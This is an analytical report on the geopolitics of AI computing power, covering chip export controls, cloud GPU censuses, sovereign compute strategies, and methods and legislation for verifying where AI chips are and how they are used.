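A state that restricts an essential input should expect most of the benefit early. Prices jump before anyone can adapt, and then the high prices make it worthwhile to develop inventions that reduce demand. Threatening a restriction may therefore be worth more than imposing one, although companies may start to adapt once they believe the threat. China's repeated two-month suspensions maintain the threat at little cost to its own exporters.

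The United States faces the same problem with AI chips. DeepSeek, which learned to train models with less computation, most closely resembles the companies that learned to use fewer rare earths. Huawei is more like the new mines in Australia, since it is trying to replace the restricted product.

American chip controls may not fail in the same way. Rare earths from a new mine are chemically identical to China's, whereas a new chip designer has to catch up with a product that improves every year. American developers can also copy any computation-saving method that DeepSeek publishes. Still, Alfaro and colleagues show that a control's estimated effect in its first year can be a poor guide to its effect after five. The same problem arises if readers apply the first-year losses from models of a Taiwan crisis to later years.

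### What the models can't yet include

**Stockpiles** can matter more than their size suggests. If a company can use its stock whenever supply falls short, its average shortfall over a year is:

average shortfall = share of supply lost − (months of stock ÷ 12)

Two months of stored chips would reduce a 60% loss of supply to an average shortfall of 43%, and a 30% loss to 13%. But Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run out within weeks in a blockade. Companies also rarely publish which chips they hold, which matters because stored memory chips don't help a car maker that needs a particular engine controller. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, recommends government reserves of minerals and backup suppliers that chipmakers have tested in advance. Without data on existing reserves and approved suppliers, nobody can work out how much more of either a country needs.

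**Contracts** decide who gets the remaining supply. In a simple model, every buyer loses the same percentage of its chips, but TSMC or a Korean memory company might serve its largest customers first, or a government might tell it whom to serve. Nvidia could then receive nearly everything it ordered while a maker of medical scanners received nothing. The contracts are confidential, so a government would have to collect their terms from companies and let approved researchers use them.

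**Mature chips**, the older and cheaper types used in cars, appliances and weapons, are hard to find in public statistics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that separate semiconductors from other electronics but still put AI processors in the same category as the chips that open car windows. One widely used trade dataset puts Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia" and does not list GPUs separately, according to World Trade Atlas (2026).

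These gaps also matter for a shock from China. In *Chained to China* (2025), USCC, a commission that advises Congress, expects a surge in Chinese production of mature chips. China also makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips. The commission thinks losing that supply would probably shut down electronics production in several American industries. An estimate that covers only minerals would therefore miss much of China's leverage.

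**Wartime behaviour** is the hardest of these to quantify. Bloomberg represents financial sanctions, export bans and investment limits as tariffs, because a trade model can handle tariffs. Banks might stop lending before any government acted, and Rhodium Group estimates that a shortage of trade finance alone could disrupt more than $270 billion of China's trade. Governments might seize chips from private companies, and countries that the models class as American allies might try to stay neutral. Researchers could at least run each scenario with several sets of allies and publish all the results, which would show how much a figure such as $10.6 trillion depends on who joins the war.

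## Countries that depend on others for computing power

Most countries make no AI chips and have few on their territory. Their companies, universities and ministries rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, or buy chips that another government could withhold. A war over Taiwan would hurt these countries, and a change in US policy could too.

Many governments now say they want sovereign compute, meaning chips and data centres that a country can use for AI under its own laws and without another state's permission. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, since few countries could control everything themselves. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead, where a country identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and chooses systems it can move between providers.

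### Where cloud providers put AI chips

A customer who rents a GPU from a large cloud provider chooses a region, which is a group of linked data centres near a named city. The provider's website shows which chips each region offers. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used this information in October 2023 to check every region of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) for five types of Nvidia chip.

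They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, had any of the chips. The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North:** 15 countries besides the United States and China had the A100, released in 2020, or the H100. Both are suitable for training AI models. India was the only one of the 15 outside the Global North.
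- **Compute South:** 13 countries had nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which is slow for training but good enough to run many finished models.
- **Compute Desert:** All other countries had no AI chips in these public clouds. They included rich countries such as Norway as well as the poorest ones.

Taiwan, despite its chip factories, was in the Compute South.

US export controls explain why no region in China offered the H100, but not why the chip was missing from almost every other country. Ten experts interviewed for the study pointed to a difference between training and running models. A developer in Chile can send a training job to Virginia with little loss of performance, so providers put their best chips in a few large sites. A voice assistant has to answer quickly and works better from a data centre near its users, so providers spread older chips more widely. If this explanation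 is right, growing demand for AI in poorer countries will not necessarily bring them chips for training.

In June 2025 the same team published a second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu), which added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports its main counts:

| | 2023 census | 2025 census |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 6 | 9 |
| Regions | 187 | 225 |
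| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with chips for training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips only for running models | 13 | 9 |

Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100s in 2023, but in 2025 the researchers found AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil. It is unclear whether the providers had withdrawn their old chips or the researchers had stopped counting them.

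### What a census of public clouds misses

The main weakness of both censuses is that they don't show how many chips a region has. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with thousands. Providers treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts would or could supply any. The OECD has adopted and automated the method, but its data have the same limitation and also put the A100 in the same top tier as the far faster B300.

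The first census also left out Google's own chips, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland was classed as Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in the Compute North, yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists them among the US allies with no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating. The census is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power a country has, though it is a fair guide to what a start-up or university can rent locally.

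### How three governments can have a claim on one data centre

If a French company runs a data centre in Senegal with Nvidia chips, Senegal can inspect the building, tax it and enforce local law there. France can give the company orders, because international law lets a state regulate its nationals abroad. The United States can restrict where the chips go next and, under its newest rules, which customers may use them.

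Governments' legal claims to data can conflict. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data from an American company even if it stores the data abroad, where local law may forbid handing it over. Which government prevails depends on which one the company obeys and what the two governments have agreed.

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of its owner and the nationality of the chip designer. In the second census, American providers ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese providers 39 and European providers six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. Only 26 of the 132 regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere. If sovereignty requires both a local site and a local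 operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had it, though small local providers outside the census might add a few more countries.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked beyond the large cloud providers. They searched news reports, government announcements and industry sources for data centre projects outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI.

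Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the value, and they could not identify an operator for another 36%. The domestic share could therefore be almost anywhere between 11% and about 47%. This makes it hard to judge how far governments have brought computing power under local control.

They also estimated how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest:

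54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This figure may be too high because it is based on money invested, as a measure of computing power, and probably omits many Chinese data centres. It also measures possible legal claims rather than control, since a host government could refuse to cooperate.

### Four ways to get computing power

A country can try to build its own computing capacity. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, with more than $100 billion in planned investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it still depends on American technology and has accepted American rules on using it. Few countries could afford even a much smaller project, such as a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

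A country that gives up on training the most advanced models can still make good use of AI for much less money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open-weight models for its own sensitive work on domestic infrastructure costing tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and could adapt a model to a national language for less than $10 million.

**Countries can pool resources.** European governments built the LUMI supercomputer together, which shows that this can work. The European Union has since planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later no construction had begun. Pooling spreads the cost, but the partners have to agree on where to build and who can use the machines. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even a modest shared reserve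 of computing power would make dependence reversible, because without one a government has few alternatives when a foreign supplier ignores its rules.

Some countries try to host foreign data centres. Kenya, for example, is using its geothermal energy to attract a data centre campus with foreign partners. A host can tax the site and require it to follow local law, but it must supply land, water and electricity. Some governments try to force companies to build locally by banning the export of certain data. Heyes (2026) warns in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* that this can backfire in a small market, where a provider may leave rather than pay for a separate data centre. Turkey can impose such rules more safely because a data centre there can also serve nearby countries.

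A dependent country can align with one major power. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This is probably the fastest way to get a large number of the best chips, but it also gives one government the most influence over those chips.

The first of these choices often turns into the last. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index which found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products for "AI sovereignty". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give buyers more control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of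 ending it.

### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed in June 2026 that the United States and other democracies build AI infrastructure together through a loose network rather than a formal organisation. Members would speed up their reviews of each other's investments, jointly finance supplies of critical minerals and cooperate on AI safety research. American export rules could also favour members.

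They argue that the United States needs such partners because its power grid is short of capacity and local opposition to data centres is growing. Canada has hydroelectric power, and Australia has sunlight for solar power. With India included, the coalition would generate considerably more electricity than China. Members would gain tax revenue and more say over how companies develop AI.

To find out what makes a country attractive to builders, they modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus what the site would be worth afterwards, and counts money that arrives later as worth less. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion. It would lose this much from each of the following changes:

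| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising electricity. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

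The cost of a delay follows almost directly from one assumption. The model discounts future income by about 6% a year, so moving a $10 billion project back by a year reduces its value by:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = about $570 million

That is very close to the model's $550 million. A company would lose more from waiting if it needed a higher return or fell behind its competitors in the meantime, so the advice to build faster is fairly safe.

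The ranking of countries is much less certain. The UAE comes first, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. But the model assumes that a data centre earns the same income everywhere, and a 5% rise in income increases a site's value by about 8.5%. A difference of about 2% in rental prices would therefore cancel the UAE's lead. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices, they found most of the countries within 10% of each other and South Korea 23% higher. Those prices were for older chips, but they suggest that differences in income could easily reorder the list.

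The UAE, the top-ranked country, is also not a democracy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the Gulf states useful partners but advise against relying on them heavily, partly because of their ties to China. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In the model, a long war would drop the UAE to sixth place.

The model measures profit, so it can't show whether hosting data centres brings political influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host data centres to the oil exporters in OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to shut that supply down. But a country that needs foreign chips would struggle to withstand the American response if it shut down American-run data centres.

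### An objection from outside the coalition

*The Compute Hierarchy*, an essay from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, offers grounds for objecting to such a coalition, although it isn't a reply to Carnegie. It builds on the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that a state that dominates security, production, finance or knowledge can shape other countries' choices without giving orders. The essay proposes compute as a fifth source of this power, or as something the other four increasingly depend on. On this view, a coalition that controlled most of the world's AI chips and data centres would set terms for everyone else, including countries that threaten none of its members.

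Governments in the Global South are increasingly concerned that companies collect data in their countries, process it abroad and use it to benefit richer countries. In a brief published by the Indian think tank ORF, Heyes reports this concern from ORF's discussions with partners.

Carnegie's proposal does little to answer either concern. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the countries that contribute something valuable, such as clean power, land, capital or fast permits, to have the most influence. A poor country with a weak grid has little to offer, so it would probably remain a customer whether the coalition or China succeeded.

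### How secure borrowed access has been

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have turned the world's dependence on American chips into a formal ranking. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access.
- Most other countries would have faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Some American allies were in this group and objected.
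- Countries under a US arms embargo would have been almost completely cut off.

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about four months to perform that many 16-bit operations.

Washington abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, after four months and before its main obligations took effect, so nobody can measure what its caps would have done. Carnegie estimates that a data centre takes about two to three and a half years to go from approval to operation, so a government could plan a site under one set of American rules and open it under another. Carnegie suggests a more durable version of the rule, perhaps negotiated with allies, but a later president could drop that too.

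The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a more direct test because it took away models that customers were already using. A Commerce Department letter on 12 June led the company to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

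The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but allies had no warning and at first no exemption. The department published no criteria for its decision. France's president said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

A domestic data centre would not have protected its users from losing access to these models. Customers of the big cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the company that supplied the models. A country needed another model that it could run itself, such as an open-weight one. That protection is also uncertain, because by July there were reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of models and enough hardware to run them.

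Relying on another country for computing power has been compared to relying on its satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to keep foreign customers connected, but in June the government's order overrode that interest.

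### What dependence costs and whether sovereign compute reduces it

Much of the research on dependent countries comes from people outside them. The Oxford census team worked at universities in Britain, Finland and Australia, and Carnegie is in Washington. Richardson and colleagues used a standard question in English to search for projects in 193 countries, so they may have missed local reporting. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects they found.

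Governments could fill much of this gap. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. If a register also recorded the number of chips, the owner and who can shut the site down remotely, it would provide most of the information missing from the censuses. Researchers in Kenya or Chile could then study their own country's position without relying on a cloud provider's website.

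No published estimate seems to show what dependence costs a country. The June 2026 interruption offers a way to make one. Researchers could compare companies that had built Anthropic's models into their work with similar companies that used another developer's models, before, during and after the interruption. The difference in output or missed deadlines would give a loss per day. A government could then estimate what a domestic fallback is worth:

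yearly benefit = chance of a cut-off each year × days it lasts × loss per day × share of the loss the fallback prevents

Suppose a country expects a 19-day cut-off once every five years, would lose $10 million on each day of it, and could prevent half of that loss with its own system. The benefit is 20% × 19 × $10 million × 50%, or $19 million a year. A $100 million system that lasts five years costs $20 million a year before electricity and staff, so it would not quite pay for itself. It would easily pay for itself if cut-offs lasted two months. Losses from short interruptions can't be used to work out how much a country would lose in a long one, or what it gives up beforehand to avoid being cut off.

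Nobody seems to have tested whether sovereign compute makes a country more independent, either. A government could do so by disconnecting a supposedly sovereign data centre from its foreign suppliers for a week, with no software updates, remote support or outside licence checks, and recording which services fail. This would reveal hidden technical dependence, but not how soon the site would need new chips.

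It is hard to test whether having domestically operated data centres makes a country more politically independent. Researchers could check whether countries with more of them make fewer concessions in negotiations with Washington or Beijing, such as promises to limit work with the other side. But countries that are already rich and influential are the most likely to build such data centres, so researchers would have to compare the same countries before and after they built them. Most large national projects are too new for this comparison.

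## Whether anyone can verify where chips are and what they do

American export rules limit where AI chips may go and who may use them, and enforcing those rules requires checking whether buyers comply. The scale of smuggling into China suggests that existing checks miss a lot. A US-China agreement to limit AI would be even harder to verify, because each government would need convincing evidence about chips on the other's territory.

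### Three kinds of check

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. Some check where a chip is, some check who buys or rents it, and some check what the customer uses it for.

| What it checks | Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | Low |
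| Location | On-site inspection | High | High |
| Location | Fixed video cameras | Medium | Medium, during setup |
| Location | Live video tour | Medium | Medium |
| Location | Recalling random chips | High | Medium |
| Location | Timing a chip's replies | High | Low |
| User | Stricter customer checks | Medium | Low |
| User | Audits of customer checks | Medium | Low |
| Use | Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Low | Low |
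| Use | Audits of rented compute | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not test results. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded organisation with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. No method of checking who uses chips, or what they use them for, gets that rating, because these methods rely heavily on records that companies supply.

BIS has a small budget and old technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. They would therefore leave much of the work to exporters and to independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

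### Checking where a chip is

The cheapest of the highly rated methods measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. The manufacturer updates the chip's built-in software so that the chip can identify itself with a secret key.
2. The manufacturer sets up trusted servers at known locations near large data centres.
3. BIS periodically asks the exporter or owner to run a check. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes.

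No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays.

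Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same 2024 study for a total of less than $1 million over several years. The estimates conflict, but even the higher one is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

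The method works only after the owner has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. It also depends on knowing that the right chip replied. Nvidia didn't design its chips to protect their secret keys from an expert with physical access, which makes the "high" rating seem generous.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips without a key. Chips of the same model have tiny manufacturing differences, which affect the order in which parts of a chip finish a shared task. They rented 24 H200s and ran their test 20 times on each. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

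Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling a million apart, and nobody knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or ages. The distance estimate depends on the timing of each run, which takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation could make the estimate wrong by more than 4,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel say the timing must be consistent but do not report how much it varied.

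BIS could also recall chips at random. It would choose serial numbers from a registry, which it would first have to create, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. A small sample can reveal a large diversion:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips recalled)

If 10% of a company's chips are missing, recalling 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of exposing at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance is 26%. Random recalls could also show what share of exported chips had been diverted, a figure for which current smuggling estimates rely on guesswork.

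Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a substitute, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Checking who uses a chip and what for

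Checks on users resemble the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. For a high-risk sale, the exporter would collect the buyer's registration, owners, directors, data centre addresses and intended use. It would then check the names against the Entity List and other US restriction lists, search commercial databases for hidden links between companies, and send BIS a signed form with the supporting documents. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they can't show what happens to the chips afterwards. A database with old ownership records will also miss some links.

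To check use, an auditor could start with the amount of compute a customer rents:

1. The cloud provider gathers its billing records and the logs that show which chips each customer used.
2. It calculates the computation behind each job.
3. It adds up the jobs for each customer and compares the total with the hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to BIS or an auditor.

The second step uses this formula:

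computation = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, well above this customer's total. But a provider can't see what the customer rents elsewhere, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information.

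They wrote before the remote access rule of November 2026, when such audits had little legal purpose. The rule gives the audits a legal purpose, but its threshold applies to the capacity a customer can use rather than the total work done, so auditors would also need to know how many chips of each type a customer could use at once.

The total doesn't show what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Most of its alerts could still be false if few jobs are AI training. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, and the software classified 95% of both training and other jobs correctly, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct. Recommendation systems, which the November rule exempts, also need training, so detecting training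 would not show whether a customer qualifies for the exemption.

Detailed usage records can expose a company's plans, and European privacy law may limit what a provider can send to Washington. Some designs would reveal less. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a chip could measure its own distance from a trusted server and report only that it was in a permitted area. Ansari thinks better engineering can't entirely remove the conflict between privacy and verification, because stronger privacy generally means weaker evidence.

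### Which hardware mechanisms exist

Ansari reviewed proposals for monitoring or controlling AI chips and sorted 20 mechanisms into levels by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
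| Needs research and often new chips | Meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that need several governments' approval, chips that limit their own connections to other chips |

One design for metering a chip's use would spread 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop part of the chip until the regulator issued a new licence. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured such a chip or tested whether it could resist physical attack.

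Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in early 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that this period could end by about 2032 or last until 2036. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Chip companies may have made more progress in private.

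### The Chip Security Act

US Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro smuggling case, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

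Under a version of the bill dated 28 June (House Rules Committee, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have one year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that allows reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Location signals, inspections or statements from companies could all qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the requirement could mean anything from near-continuous location checks to more paperwork.

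Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sensible because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors in person.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. That version also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which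 covers chipmaking equipment.

A separate proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for statistics, because a lack of reports could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody had looked.

### Whether tracking would drive buyers away

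The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

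The industry also fears losing exports, because foreign customers might not want a chip that sends data to an American company and might buy from Huawei instead. But three companies that develop location technology told congressional leaders in a letter that they expect better checks to speed up export approvals and open new markets. NBC reported on the letter, and Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relayed the report. The companies acknowledge in the letter that they would profit from the requirement.

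In the short run, few buyers could switch, because AMD's exports would fall under the same law as Nvidia's and Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese production grows, and it applies much more to an off-switch than to a location check. Buyers can tolerate a supplier knowing which country a chip is in, but an off-switch would let a foreign government shut down their data centres.

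Nobody appears to have measured how many buyers would leave, but Nvidia could supply some early evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America. If Nvidia published the share of customers in each country who turn the software on, researchers could see where resistance is greatest, though customers may decline it for unrelated reasons.

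### Checking an agreement between rival states

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need more than stricter export enforcement. Export rules let the United States set conditions on American chips, but an agreement would also have to cover Huawei's chips. China would have little reason to trust location checks run on Nvidia's servers, and the United States would have the same doubts about checks run on Huawei's.

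Both sides would also have to deal with chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that engineers could develop an add-on location device in one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. But someone would first have to find the chips, and a government that wanted to cheat would not declare all of them.

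The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began combining inspections with wider information about each country. For AI, that information could include satellite images and electricity use, but these give imprecise estimates, such as Epoch AI's wide range for Huawei's Horinger campus. Companies have also trained small language models on computers spread across continents, a method that would make a secret training run harder to notice.

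Ansari finds that several of the mechanisms that would help a treaty most, such as meters and proof of training, are among the least developed. Ansari also argues that tampering with these mechanisms has to leave evidence that inspectors can find, but doesn't have to be impossible. That standard is more realistic when the state being inspected owns thousands of chips and has its own laboratories.

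### What nobody has tested

Location checks have had few field trials, and the published evidence consists largely of an early H100 prototype and Tee and Happel's test of 24 rented chips. A useful trial would follow several thousand chips in different countries for a year, with some owners moving chips without telling the testers. It would record how many moves the checks missed and how many false alarms they raised. If daily checks on a million chips raised false alarms 0.1% of the time, BIS would have 1,000 a day to investigate.

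People in the countries where these checks would take place have written little about them. Ansari works in England, but much of the debate concerns American law and agencies. No published study seems to have asked data centre operators in Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia whether they could return a chip within 48 hours, or whether local law would let them share their customers' records.

There is even less research on what China would accept. When Congress moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy was responding to restrictions imposed by one side, so its statement offers little evidence of how China would view checks that applied to both.

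Researchers could show former officials and engineers from both countries pairs of possible agreements and ask which they would rather sign. The agreements could differ in who runs the servers, how precisely chips are located, whether inspectors may enter a data centre, and whether anyone can switch a chip off. The answers would show which conditions cause the most resistance, although former officials may be more flexible than a government in negotiations.
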